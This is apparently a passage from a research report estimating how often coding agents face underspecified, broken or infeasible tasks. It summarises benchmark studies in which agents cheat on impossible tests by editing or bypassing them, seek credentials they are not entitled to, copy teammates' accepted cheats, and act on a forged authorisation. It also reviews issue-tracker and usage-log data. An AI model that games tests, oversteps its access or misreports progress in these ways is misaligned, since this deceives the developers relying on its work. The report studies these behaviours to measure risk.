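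Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always work. In *Reward Hacking*, an instruction not to cheat cut the cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the computer-use tasks, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Rogero reproduces a 2025 table from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Specifying what the agent should do at a flawed test, as the strictest ImpossibleBench wording does, may help, but no one has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same tasks and models.

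Restricting access to the tests works more reliably. Hiding them brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on solvable tasks. Making them read-only preserved that performance and removed much of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It helped less with models that had other ways of passing. A company whose agents cannot write to test files should therefore use a harm rate from the read-only setting, if one exists for its model.

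### An option to hand the task back

In the main ImpossibleBench set-up, agents were instructed to stop if a test was flawed, but the software running them kept returning the test results and prompting them to try again. Zhong and colleagues then added an escalation option, which let an agent end its run immediately by submitting a set phrase to request human intervention. On the conflicting bug fixes, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. All the models did slightly worse on solvable tasks with the option, but Zhong and colleagues considered the loss small enough to recommend it.

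*Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026) is the largest test of giving agents an explicit option to escalate to a human. Chen and colleagues took 102 solvable bug fixes, added twelve kinds of fault, and ran eight models on every combination that applied, for 19,371 runs in all. Each model attempted each combination twice, once with basic tools and once with an added escalation tool and instructions on when to use it. Agents with only the basic tools could still end honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified, so the experiment measures the effect of offering escalation explicitly.

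Six of the faults were persistent barriers, which only outside help could remove. Chen and colleagues counted a request as unsafe if the agent tried to get credentials it had no right to or undermined the tests that came with the task. They compared 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had seen enough, both times, to know that it needed help. The agent went on to make an unsafe request in 166 runs (3.89%) without the escalation tool and in 29 (0.68%) with it. None of these agents made an unsafe request before it had that evidence.

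The 3.89% is a rate of attempts, so the rate of actual damage must be lower. Runs with the tool were also shorter, which gave agents fewer opportunities to go wrong. After the evidence was in, agents made an average of 17.5 further tool calls with the tool and 38.9 without it. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison can't separate the effect of shorter runs from a change in what agents choose to do. The distinction hardly matters for calculating deployment risk, because a session that ends before any harm is harmless either way. It does matter when applying the baseline rate to other products, because these agents had 80 steps, and agents stopped after 30 might make fewer unsafe requests even without an escalation option.

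Rates also differed widely between models, which the pooled rate does not show. Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18% of its runs against persistent barriers, accounting for 98 of the 166 cases. The other seven models together had a rate of about 1.8%, and two of them, both versions of Qwen3-Coder, had no cases. The escalation tool did not help every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had three unsafe runs without the tool and five with it, and the smaller Qwen model used the tool in only about a fifth of its runs against persistent barriers.

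Agents given a tool for escalating sometimes leave a task unfinished because of a fault that would have cleared by itself. In one condition, the agent's connection to its environment failed twice and then recovered. In 10 of 816 runs with the tool, the agent escalated at that point and delivered no fix. Nine of those 10 runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

The choice of faults affects the measured rate as much as some of the safeguards do. Across all twelve kinds of fault, 167 of 8,868 baseline runs (1.88%) included an unsafe request. Including the six milder faults more than doubled the number of runs but added only one run with an unsafe request. An average over "blocked tasks" therefore depends on how many mild faults a laboratory includes.

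### False permission and the example of other agents

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, seven conflicting bug fixes from ImpossibleBench, keeping the tasks the same while varying the surrounding information. All the models could escalate, refuse or stop. The opening message disclosed that the tests contradicted each other and that changing them was out of scope. In one version, it contained nothing else of importance. Two other versions added that another agent had changed the tests, in one case without penalty and in the other with the change blocked and reversed as a violation. The last version included a forged note in which a person authorised the change.

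Zhang counts any edit to the protected tests, even one that the agent later undoes. None of the 150 valid runs without the forged note included an edit, compared with 3 of the 52 runs with it. Two of those edits were by GPT-5.6 Sol and one was by Gemini, which restored the tests on its next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol made both of its edits in the seven runs where it had a full shell and editor as well as the forged note. It made none in seven runs with the same instructions but more restrictive tools. Two out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 64%, so there are too few runs to tell whether the tools made the difference.

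The 150 runs produced no edits, whereas GPT-5's rate a year earlier was 54%. The models in these runs were newer, knew about the contradiction from the start, and had several recognised ways to stop. Because all three conditions changed together, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

Other agents' behaviour had little effect in these experiments, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, found a very large effect. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. They included 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The tasks were ImpossibleBench puzzles, mostly with one wrong test. Every agent had instructions not to bypass the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if the task could not be completed as specified.

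Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

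When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one (34%) still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, at least before the system had accepted anything. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

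All of these agents had an escalation option, so having one does not guarantee a low rate. The rate also depends on what exactly an agent learns from its peers. Zhang's agents read a short report that someone had changed the tests, while Vaid's could open working code. The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Even the choice of puzzle can greatly change the rate of cheating. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first puzzle, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second puzzle, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

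### Defective tasks in the benchmark

Code written for an impossible task is supposed to fail the tests for one known reason. Zhong and colleagues ran each altered set of bug-fix tests against the original correct solution and the unchanged code, and dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The check catches tests that can still be passed, but it misses test files that don't run at all, because those fail with any code, as the tests for a valid impossible task should.

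In November 2026 Khursheed and colleagues reported many broken test files. In the SWE-bench part, the benchmark's patch that inserts the altered tests had broken 54 of 348 one-off tasks (16%) and 66 of 348 conflicting ones (19%). The altered file did not compile, crashed on loading because of an undefined name, or lacked another file that the original test patch adds. In each version, only one of the 103 puzzles was broken. Khursheed and colleagues excluded all of these tasks from their own results.

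The defects most likely make the measured rates too low. When a test file can't run, the usual shortcuts don't lead to a pass, so the run counts as honest whatever the agent was trying to do. If the 2025 runs included the same broken files and GPT-5 never passed one of them, its rate on the intact tasks would be about 90% for the one-off bug fixes, rather than 76%, and about 67% for the conflicting ones, rather than 54%. If it instead passed every broken task by rewriting the test file, those rates would be about 72% and 43%. The first case seems closer to the truth, since an agent that merely repairs the file still faces the contradictory test inside it.

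The size of the error may also vary by model. A model that readily edits tests can get a broken test file to pass, while one that prefers to write code around the tests can't, so the defects could distort a ranking of models as well as an average. Because a person could fix a test file that doesn't compile, about one in six of these supposedly infeasible tasks counts as broken under the definitions used for weighting.

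### Which rates fit which task type

The table sets the main results side by side. A slash separates two settings, and the rates appear in the same order.

| Study and model | Kind of block | What counts as harm | Instructions | Escalation option | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | One wrong test, bug fix | Passing the tests | Strict | No | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | Contradictory tests, bug fix | Passing the tests | Strict | No / yes | 54% / 9% |
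| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 | Contradictory tests, puzzle | Passing the tests | Loose / strict | No | 92% / 1% |
| *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problem | Cheating | None against cheating / some | Not stated | 37.5% / 20.0% |
| *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible computer-use task | Cheating | Neutral / against cheating | Not stated | 13.3% / 3.8% |
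| Chen and colleagues, eight models | Fault that needs outside help | Unsafe request, even if refused | Honest unverified ending allowed | No / yes | 3.89% / 0.68% |
| Chen and colleagues, eight models | None | Unsafe request, even if refused | Honest unverified ending allowed | No | 0 of 816 |
| Zhang, three models | Contradictory tests, disclosed | Any edit to protected tests | Strict, without / with forged permission | Yes | 0 of 150 / 3 of 52 |
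| Vaid, GPT-5.6 Luna | One wrong test, puzzle | Passing by a forbidden route | Rule against bypassing tests | Yes | 7% alone / 94% after an accepted cheat |

Each figure in these rows applies to a specific combination of model, block, rule, instructions and tools, so averaging them into a single "impossible-task harm rate" would not describe any particular agent. The figures vary widely even for one model. GPT-5.6 Sol made unsafe requests in about 4% of its runs against persistent barriers, and in none when it had the escalation tool. It left the tests alone in Zhang's experiments unless it had the forged note. Yet its rate in OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks was 48%.

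For infeasible coding tasks, the best candidates are the ImpossibleBench rates for bug fixes, with the broken files removed and an escalation option included only if the real product has one. The choice of rate has a large effect on the total. In the earlier worked example, which used invented frequencies, infeasible tasks made up 0.5% of sessions and the other types contributed 1,285 harmful sessions per million. Using GPT-5's 54% rate for the infeasible tasks would bring the total to 3,985 per million, and using its 9% rate would bring it to 1,735. The newer models also need their own figures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

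A wrong unit test makes a task infeasible in the laboratory because the agent may not change the test and has no one to ask. In an actual project, the developer could correct the test in a minute, so someone sorting real sessions would probably call the task broken rather than infeasible. If the frequency data include such sessions under "broken", the ImpossibleBench rates belong there too.

The persistent barriers in Chen and colleagues' study fit the broken type without any such adjustment. The rate used should be the one for the model in question, since rates without the escalation tool ranged from 0% to 18% across models. Faults that only prevent the agent from verifying its work should have a separate, much lower rate, because they led to one unsafe request in 2,080 runs.

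In the same study, none of the 816 runs without a fault or the 1,632 runs with a temporary fault included an unsafe request. Zero cases in 2,448 runs suggest an upper limit of roughly 0.12% on the true rate for ordinary tasks, or somewhat higher because the runs reuse the same 102 tasks. This limit covers only the few kinds of misconduct that Chen and colleagues looked for. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts from ordinary, solvable tasks that their reviewer models had flagged, and most of the ones they read contained cheating attempts.

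Vaid's 94% rate applies only where agents share a record that already contains an accepted cheat. Using it would require treating such sessions as a separate task type with its own frequency.

None of these experiments gives a harm rate for underspecified tasks. Trinh and colleagues measured whether agents ask the right question about a gap in a request, but an agent that doesn't ask may only build the wrong thing, which most rules for counting harm would exclude.

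## Frequency estimates from issue trackers

An issue tracker is a shared list where software users and developers record bugs and requests. Trackers are a natural source of deployment frequencies because each entry describes something someone wanted done, and many also record the outcome.

### What a tracker records

An entry in an issue tracker, called an issue or a bug report, starts with a title and a description. Other people then comment, attach logs or screenshots, and add labels until somebody closes it. In Bugzilla and Jira, two common trackers, whoever closes a report also picks a resolution, such as Fixed, Duplicate, Invalid or Won't Fix. GitHub, the source of most of the data below, has only "open" and "closed", and any further detail goes in optional labels. Anyone with a solution can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Automatic checks usually build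 the software and run its tests, and the project's maintainers then merge or reject the change.

Several of these fields hint at a blocked task, but each of them can also mean something else.

| Field | Task type it hints at | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Needs more information" | Underspecified | A detail would help, but a developer could manage without it |
| "Cannot reproduce" | Underspecified or broken | Another change has already fixed the bug |
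| "Invalid" | Infeasible, if the request rests on a false belief | The software works as intended and there is nothing to do |
| "Won't fix" | Infeasible | The maintainers don't want the change |
| Failed build or tests | Broken | The proposed change is itself faulty |

Researchers have to read the entries to know which meaning applies, so the useful studies sample a few hundred to a few thousand of them.

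### How developers rated the tasks in SWE-bench

The largest effort to rate issues by hand came out of SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplies ImpossibleBench's bug-fixing tasks. SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests from the pull request that resolved the issue then determine whether the agent's solution passes.

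For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers rated 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the description left out, and separately on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use, and OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks were underspecified and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified.

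Keeping the most severe rating raises these shares. For 38.3% of tasks, at least one of the three developers rated the task badly underspecified. The average developer may have given that rating to anywhere from 12.8% to 38.3% of tasks, depending on how often the three agreed. OpenAI wanted a clean benchmark, so it accepted that the filter was probably too strict. The typical judgement is more useful than the harshest one for estimating frequency.

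The 61.1% is a poor guide to how often tasks are broken in real use. For example, one scikit-learn issue is about a function that ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers chose later, in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent working for that project would face no such test. It could choose a sensible fix or ask, and a maintainer would review the result. The share of underspecified issues is a better guide to real use, because a vague description is vague for anyone who reads it, although an agent in real use may also have the comments to go on.

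OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new review of 138 benchmark tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the issue never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other problems.

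The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. All 500 had passed the earlier screening, so even three readers per task miss many defects. Success rates can't replace reading the tasks to find defects, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training.

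OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). "Broken" is broader here than in the weighting scheme because it includes tasks whose tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes, which does not block an agent. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often.

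OpenAI attributes the defects to the material's origin. People wrote these issues and tests for one another, often over long exchanges, so the description, code and tests may not match once someone turns them into a standalone task. Much of the underspecification in such benchmarks therefore comes from this conversion, and the original developers could have resolved it with a comment.

### When developers cannot reproduce a bug

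Bug-report studies instead show where human developers got stuck. Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, searched 188,319 reports from five open-source trackers and one company. Developers had marked 32,124 of them (17%) as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for the Firefox browser. These figures exclude reports that developers had closed as duplicates or invalid.

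In a sample of 1,643 non-reproducible reports, only 14% lacked necessary information. Another 45% described a bug that other changes had apparently fixed already, 24% depended on differences between the reporter's computer and the developer's, and 12% came from disagreements about what the software should do. Since 17% of all reports were non-reproducible, the 14% figure suggests that about 2.4% of all reports stalled for lack of information.

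This figure is rough, partly because of how Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues drew the sample. The company supplied 643 of the 1,643 sampled reports but only 2% of all non-reproducible reports, so its reports count for far too much in the pooled shares. The shares also differ between projects. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) examined 576 newer non-reproducible reports and found missing information behind 13.8% of those for Eclipse, a programming tool, but only 1.5% of those for Firefox.

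Incomplete bug reports are far more common than reports that block the person working on them. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 49% of bug reports contained no steps for reproducing the bug. In *An Empirical Investigation into the Reproduction of Bug Reports for Android Apps* (2023), 92% of the reports lacked at least one step, even though the researchers had selected reports that could be reproduced. A tester can presumably work out most of the missing steps from the app. Counting every incomplete request as underspecified would therefore greatly inflate the frequency estimate.

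Some obstacles probably stop agents more often than people, so human records may understate how often agents get stuck on them. Among the Firefox reports that Rahman and colleagues read, 4.3% involved restricted access, such as a bug that appears only on a website where the developer has no account. Another 2.4% involved touch and gestures, which are hard to imitate exactly. An agent in a sandbox will usually have fewer accounts than a developer and no touchscreen.

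### What "won't fix" records

The "won't fix" label appears to be a poor marker of infeasible requests, because developers mostly use it for other reasons. In *Won't We Fix this Issue?*, Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo (2019) read 667 issues with this label from 97 projects and classified each by the reason the developers gave for closing it. The largest group, 47.8%, asked for features that already existed or that nobody needed. Another 14.5% proposed changes that the developers thought irrelevant, and 10.8% were not bugs. Only 4.9% were impossible or too expensive to fix, and the study did not separate the two.

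*Deciphering WONTFIX* (Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty, 2025), a later study of more popular projects, had similar results. It sampled 400 of the 44,376 "won't fix" issues in GitHub projects with at least 10,000 stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). It classified 11% of the sample as technically infeasible, too difficult, or not worth the added complexity. A quarter had drawn no real discussion, 14% had a satisfactory workaround, 9% interested nobody, and 7% were not in English.

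The "won't fix" label therefore mainly records priorities. Counting every "won't fix" issue as infeasible would overstate the number of infeasible issues at least ninefold on Curtis and colleagues' figures, and about twentyfold on Panichella and colleagues'. The label also covers some underspecified reports. Developers told Rahman and colleagues that they close a report as "won't fix" when the reporter doesn't supply missing details in time, for example within two weeks.

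In the sample by Curtis and colleagues, a further 10% of the issues were caused by faults in another project's software, which the maintainers could not change. An agent with access to only one repository would also be blocked. Somebody else could still fix the fault, so most of these tasks would be broken rather than infeasible.

The label can also miss infeasible requests. Only 29.6% of the 3,132 projects used it, and in the others an impossible request may stay open or be closed without explanation. Curtis and colleagues did not count the projects' other issues, so their 11% cannot be converted into a share of all requests.

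Panichella and colleagues collected 6,330 closed issues from 279 popular projects, and 1,844 of them (29.1%) carried some version of the "won't fix" label. If 4.9% of those were impossible or too expensive, they made up about 1.4% of all the closed issues. This figure is probably high for software in general, because the researchers chose projects in the programming language C#, where they expected to find many "won't fix" issues.

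### Why agents' pull requests fail

Since 2025, trackers have also contained work by agents. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them. The reasons for rejection show that the other 28.52% is not a measure of how often agents met blocked tasks.

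Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. In 228 cases nobody had meaningfully engaged with the proposal, and in 142 somebody had already done the same work elsewhere. Builds or tests failed in 99 cases. Seven pull requests were based on a misunderstanding of the task. Licensing or ownership problems blocked four, for example because the project required a signed contributor agreement. An agent can't properly supply that signature itself, but such cases are a very small part of the total.

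*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examines the 8,106 bug fixes in the same dataset. Maintainers merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging. In a sample of 326 of the closed fixes, another pull request had solved the problem in 22.1%, tests failed in 18.1%, and the fix was wrong or incomplete in 15.3%. Build failures (2.1%) and deployment failures (3.1%) were rare, and together would account for about 1.4% of all the bug fixes.

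Alam and colleagues count builds that failed because of the agent's change. In a broken task, the environment is defective before the agent starts, so even that 1.4% doesn't measure how often tasks are broken. Failed tests explain 50 of the 91 closed pull requests by Codex but only 6 of the 148 by Copilot. A difference that large more likely comes from how people use the two products, or how the agents work, than from Codex users handing over more defective test suites.

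A more basic problem is that pull request data can omit honest responses to blocked tasks and count harmful ones as successes. An agent that lacks a password may stop and explain this without ever opening a pull request, while one that weakens a test to get around the missing password may have its change merged.

### Shares of reported problems

Studies of issue trackers often report the share of problems that had a certain cause, which is easy to mistake for a frequency. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined software for AI agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets and pay for services. It used language models to sort 377 GitHub issues by type of problem. Missing security controls were the most common type, at 31.3%, and 72 issues (19.1%) concerned dependencies or builds, such as a package version that users could not download.

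The 19.1% figure is a share of classified problems, so it does not show that 19.1% of tasks in such projects are broken. Jin and colleagues collected 2,275 issues and removed duplicates, advertisements, unrelated reports and feature requests that described no current obstacle. Of the 882 that remained, 505 fitted none of their seven categories. The same 72 issues are 19.1% of the classified problems, 8.2% of the filtered issues and 3.2% of all the issues collected. Even the lowest figure is a share of what people chose to report, and people rarely open an issue when an installation succeeds.

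The study gives better evidence on whether such faults can be repaired. Of the 72 dependency and build issues, 52 received a substantive response, such as a code change or usable advice, so most faults of this kind seem to belong under "broken", not "infeasible".

### Which way the biases run

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks include an issue only if somebody resolved it and the project merged the fix. This rule excludes nearly all infeasible requests, so the infeasible share in such a benchmark would be close to zero even if a third of all requests were infeasible. The rule also excludes reports too vague for anyone to act on, but the benchmark withholds the discussion that made other reports clear, so it could understate or overstate the share of underspecified tasks.

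Triage, by contrast, can make estimates from issue trackers too high. Sayagh (2025), in *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, describes how developers can discuss an issue and add details before assigning it to Copilot, which receives the whole discussion. GitHub also advises developers to keep ambiguous, sensitive and broadly scoped tasks for themselves. To the extent that they follow this advice, blocked tasks make up a smaller share of the tasks agents receive than of the whole tracker.

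Triage is not perfect, however. Sayagh compared the issues behind 3,180 Copilot pull requests and found that merged pull requests tended to come from shorter, better-scoped issues with clear guidance. Pull requests for issues that depended on outside configuration, packages or services were merged less often. In some of these cases the agent may have lacked access to what it needed, but the tasks may also have been harder.

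The largest gap in issue-tracker estimates is that they omit work that never passes through a tracker. Only 18.0% of the sessions collected from GitHub's cloud agent platform for *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) began with an assigned issue. Underspecified tasks may well be more common when someone types a request straight into an agent, because no colleague is there to point out that it is ambiguous. But that person is often still at the keyboard and can answer a question at once.

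Issue trackers most likely undercount broken tasks. A developer who finds a damaged installation will often repair it without filing a report, while an agent without the necessary permissions would be stuck. Most of these studies also cover popular open-source projects, which may have better-maintained tests and build systems than the private code many agents work on.

### The ranges that trackers support

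The ranges below are shares of issues, not of sessions. Converting them to deployment frequencies would require knowing how many issues, or parts of issues, a typical session covers.

| Task type | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | About 2% to 38% | Bug reports that stalled for lack of information; SWE-bench tasks that at least one of three developers found underspecified |
| Broken | None | Available figures cover hidden benchmark tests, faults in agents' own changes, or reported problems only |
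| Infeasible | 0% to about 1.4% | "Won't fix" issues that were impossible or too expensive, as a share of closed issues |
| Ordinary | None | The remainder depends on the unknown share of broken tasks |

The lower limit for infeasible tasks is zero because all of the 1.4% could have been possible but too expensive. The upper limit could be too low because it excludes any impossible requests without the label.

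With the invented harm rates from the worked example, R varies more across the narrow range for infeasible tasks than across the wide range for underspecified tasks. Raising the infeasible share from 0% to 1.4% increases R from about 0.13% to 0.55%. Raising the underspecified share from 2% to 38%, with an equal drop in the share of ordinary tasks, increases R from about 0.25% to 0.34%.

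## Frequency estimates from usage logs

Requests that never pass through an issue tracker are usually recorded only in the agent software's logs. There are five large studies of such logs from coding agents. None counts blocked tasks, but three of the log collections contain enough text for someone else to try counting them.

### Who and what the collections include

SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues) collects sessions from volunteers who installed Entire, a tool that saves each session alongside the code, and published those sessions on GitHub. The second version covers 707 repositories, up to September 2026. A developer who throws away everything the agent produced never publishes the log, so failed sessions are more likely to be missing than successful ones. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

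Tang and colleagues took 14,789 sessions from chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published, and another 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat. The SWE-chat sessions make up 28% of the total, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. Both leave out private projects.

Richards and colleagues collected the 635,886 sessions in AgentLogs without asking developers to sign up, because GitHub runs agents on its own servers and anyone can view their logs when they work on a public repository. The sessions include ones that ended in an error and ones whose changes nobody merged. The search covered repositories with at least 10 stars, only 2.18% of which had used the agents. The Copilot cloud agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs whose agent GitHub recorded. The records often lack custom instruction files and the comment threads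 that led to a request. This matters when counting blocked tasks, because a request that looks vague by itself may have been clear in its thread.

The other two collections contain no text. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released 4,265 sessions from the day-to-day work of 43 developers, including the study's authors. Claude Code and Codex save these logs by default, so a failed session should be as likely to appear as a successful one. To protect privacy, Zhu and colleagues removed all messages and tool output, and kept only lengths, times and token counts. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Its data record which tools an agent used and whether each call succeeded, but not what the user wanted.

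| Collection | Who is included | Size | Text of requests | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who opted in | Almost 18,000 sessions | Yes | Abandoned work, private code |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers who published chat histories, plus part of SWE-chat | 20,574 sessions | Yes | Private code, problems nobody complained about |
| AgentLogs, by Richards and colleagues | Users of GitHub's cloud agents on public repositories | 635,886 sessions in 363,624 tasks | Yes | Agents on developers' own computers, private code, some context |
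| TraceLab, by Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers | 4,265 sessions | No | Everything but lengths, times and counts |
| Copilot study, by Liu and colleagues | 3.2 million users in US regions | 13.5 million sessions | No | Requests, code and tool arguments |

AgentLogs is probably the best public starting point for counting blocked tasks, because it includes both the text and the failures. Its data come from one cloud agent that works while the user is away, so a result might not hold for an agent in an editor with a developer watching. The companies that run these products could make better estimates from their own logs.

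### Vague users and underspecified tasks

Baumann and colleagues had a language model assign the user in each session to one of four types. An expert nitpicker gives precise corrections while keeping the same goal. A vague requester gives broad instructions, leaves decisions to the agent and doesn't correct it in detail. A mind changer switches goals partway through, and "other" covers sessions too short to judge.

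In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Expert nitpickers were the largest group even in these sessions, at 36.7%, and mind changers made up 4.6%. The remaining 58.7% were vague requesters or "other". Neither group can exceed 36.7%, so vague requesters made up between 22.0% and 36.7%.

This describes users, so it should not be used as the share of underspecified tasks. The classifier was instructed to put anyone who mostly gives short commands, confirms suggestions or picks from options into the vague group. But someone who replies "the second one" to an agent's question has specified the task adequately. Someone who doesn't care how a page looks has also left out nothing important, since any sensible layout will do. A nitpicker, meanwhile, may give thirty precise instructions and still omit one crucial detail. The labels are also rough. The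 model matched the agreed human label in 69 of 100 test sessions, and the two human annotators agreed with each other in 71 of 90.

Clarifying questions seem to be a more direct but still imperfect measure. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask one in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. The true share of turns with a gap could be well above 3%, because agents overlook many gaps, as Trinh and colleagues found in the laboratory. It could also be lower, because some questions only concern preferences, such as when the agent in one SWE-chat session paused to check which workflow the user preferred.

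### The causes of visible breakdowns

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring underspecification in real use. They used a language model to assign one or two causes to each of 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something. The model assigned an underspecified instruction as a cause in 15.36% of the episodes. This category also includes ambiguous and inconsistent instructions, which fits the definition of an underspecified task fairly well.

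The 15.36% figure is the share of complaints that stem from underspecified instructions, but it is most often misread as the share of tasks that are underspecified. Suppose 1,000 tasks lead to 100 complaints, 15 of which stem from underspecified instructions. Those 15 could come from 300 underspecified tasks, with the agent guessing right or asking in the other 285, or from only 20. The share of complaints is 15% in both cases, while the share of tasks that are underspecified is 30% in the first and 2% in the second. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the study rules out either case.

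The data do set an upper limit on the share of sessions that contain a visible breakdown with this cause. The 15.36% amounts to about 2,480 episodes, which would affect 12% of the 20,574 sessions if each occurred in a different session. The true share is lower if some sessions contain several. This limit assumes that the model didn't miss or mislabel episodes. The count also excludes sessions in which the instructions had a gap but nobody complained.

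The study offers even less information on broken and infeasible tasks, because none of its seven causes refers to a defective environment or an impossible request. Six describe an unclear instruction or a mistake by the agent, such as acting too early or forgetting earlier context. The seventh, "cannot determine", may include some blocked tasks. It covers 26.85% of all episodes and 49.50% of those with faulty code. The category for malformed commands and tool calls, which applies to 2.87% of episodes, mostly covers agents' own errors, such as when an agent joined commands with a symbol that the user's version of PowerShell did not accept.

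Underspecified instructions caused a larger share of breakdowns in code editors (17.65%) than on the command line (11.15%). Breakdowns overall were also more frequent in editors, at 0.132 per user turn compared with 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 2.3 breakdowns from underspecified instructions per 100 turns in editors and 0.6 on the command line, a fourfold difference.

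Tang and colleagues suggest that developers use editors for close collaboration and the command line for handing over larger pieces of work. A developer who watches every step will object more often. The agents and tasks also differed between the two groups, so the comparison doesn't show that people write vaguer requests in editors. Weighting needs a separate frequency estimate for each kind of product.

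From February 2025 to April 2026, the breakdown rate fell by about 0.8 per 100 user turns each month, according to a linear fit. Constraint violations and false progress reports made up a growing share of breakdowns over this period, but they may still have become less frequent per turn because the overall rate fell.

The share of cases in which the agent misread the developer's intent fell in the data as a whole, but showed no significant trend within either editor or command-line sessions. This problem is the one most closely tied to underspecified instructions. The overall share probably fell because command-line sessions, where misread intent is less common, made up more of the later data. The estimated frequency of underspecified tasks could likewise fall simply because users had moved from one product to another.

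### Why a failed session may not contain an infeasible task

Counting failures is the easiest way to look for infeasible tasks, since logs record errors even when they contain no text. In the Copilot study, commands, builds and one of the editing tools succeeded only about 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues also identified a group of turns, 9% of the total, in which tool failures led to long loops of retries. These turns typically involved 36 calls to the language model.

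Most of these failures probably don't involve a blocked task. A developer who asks an agent to fix a crash expects it to run the program and see the crash. The error message from a failed build often leads to the solution, and Liu and colleagues' review of individual turns found agents hitting failed builds and missing packages before reaching a working result. Other errors come from the service. In about 6.4% of sessions, the user or the system switched to another model, mostly in response to errors or usage limits.

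A failed session is better evidence of a blocked or impossible task than a failed command is, but it is still weak evidence. A language model rated the success of every SWE-chat session from 0 to 100, and 12.5% scored below 50. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions. Most often, the user had interrupted and left before the agent produced anything useful, or the agent had done work unrelated to the request. In one session that scored 10, the task was feasible, but the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

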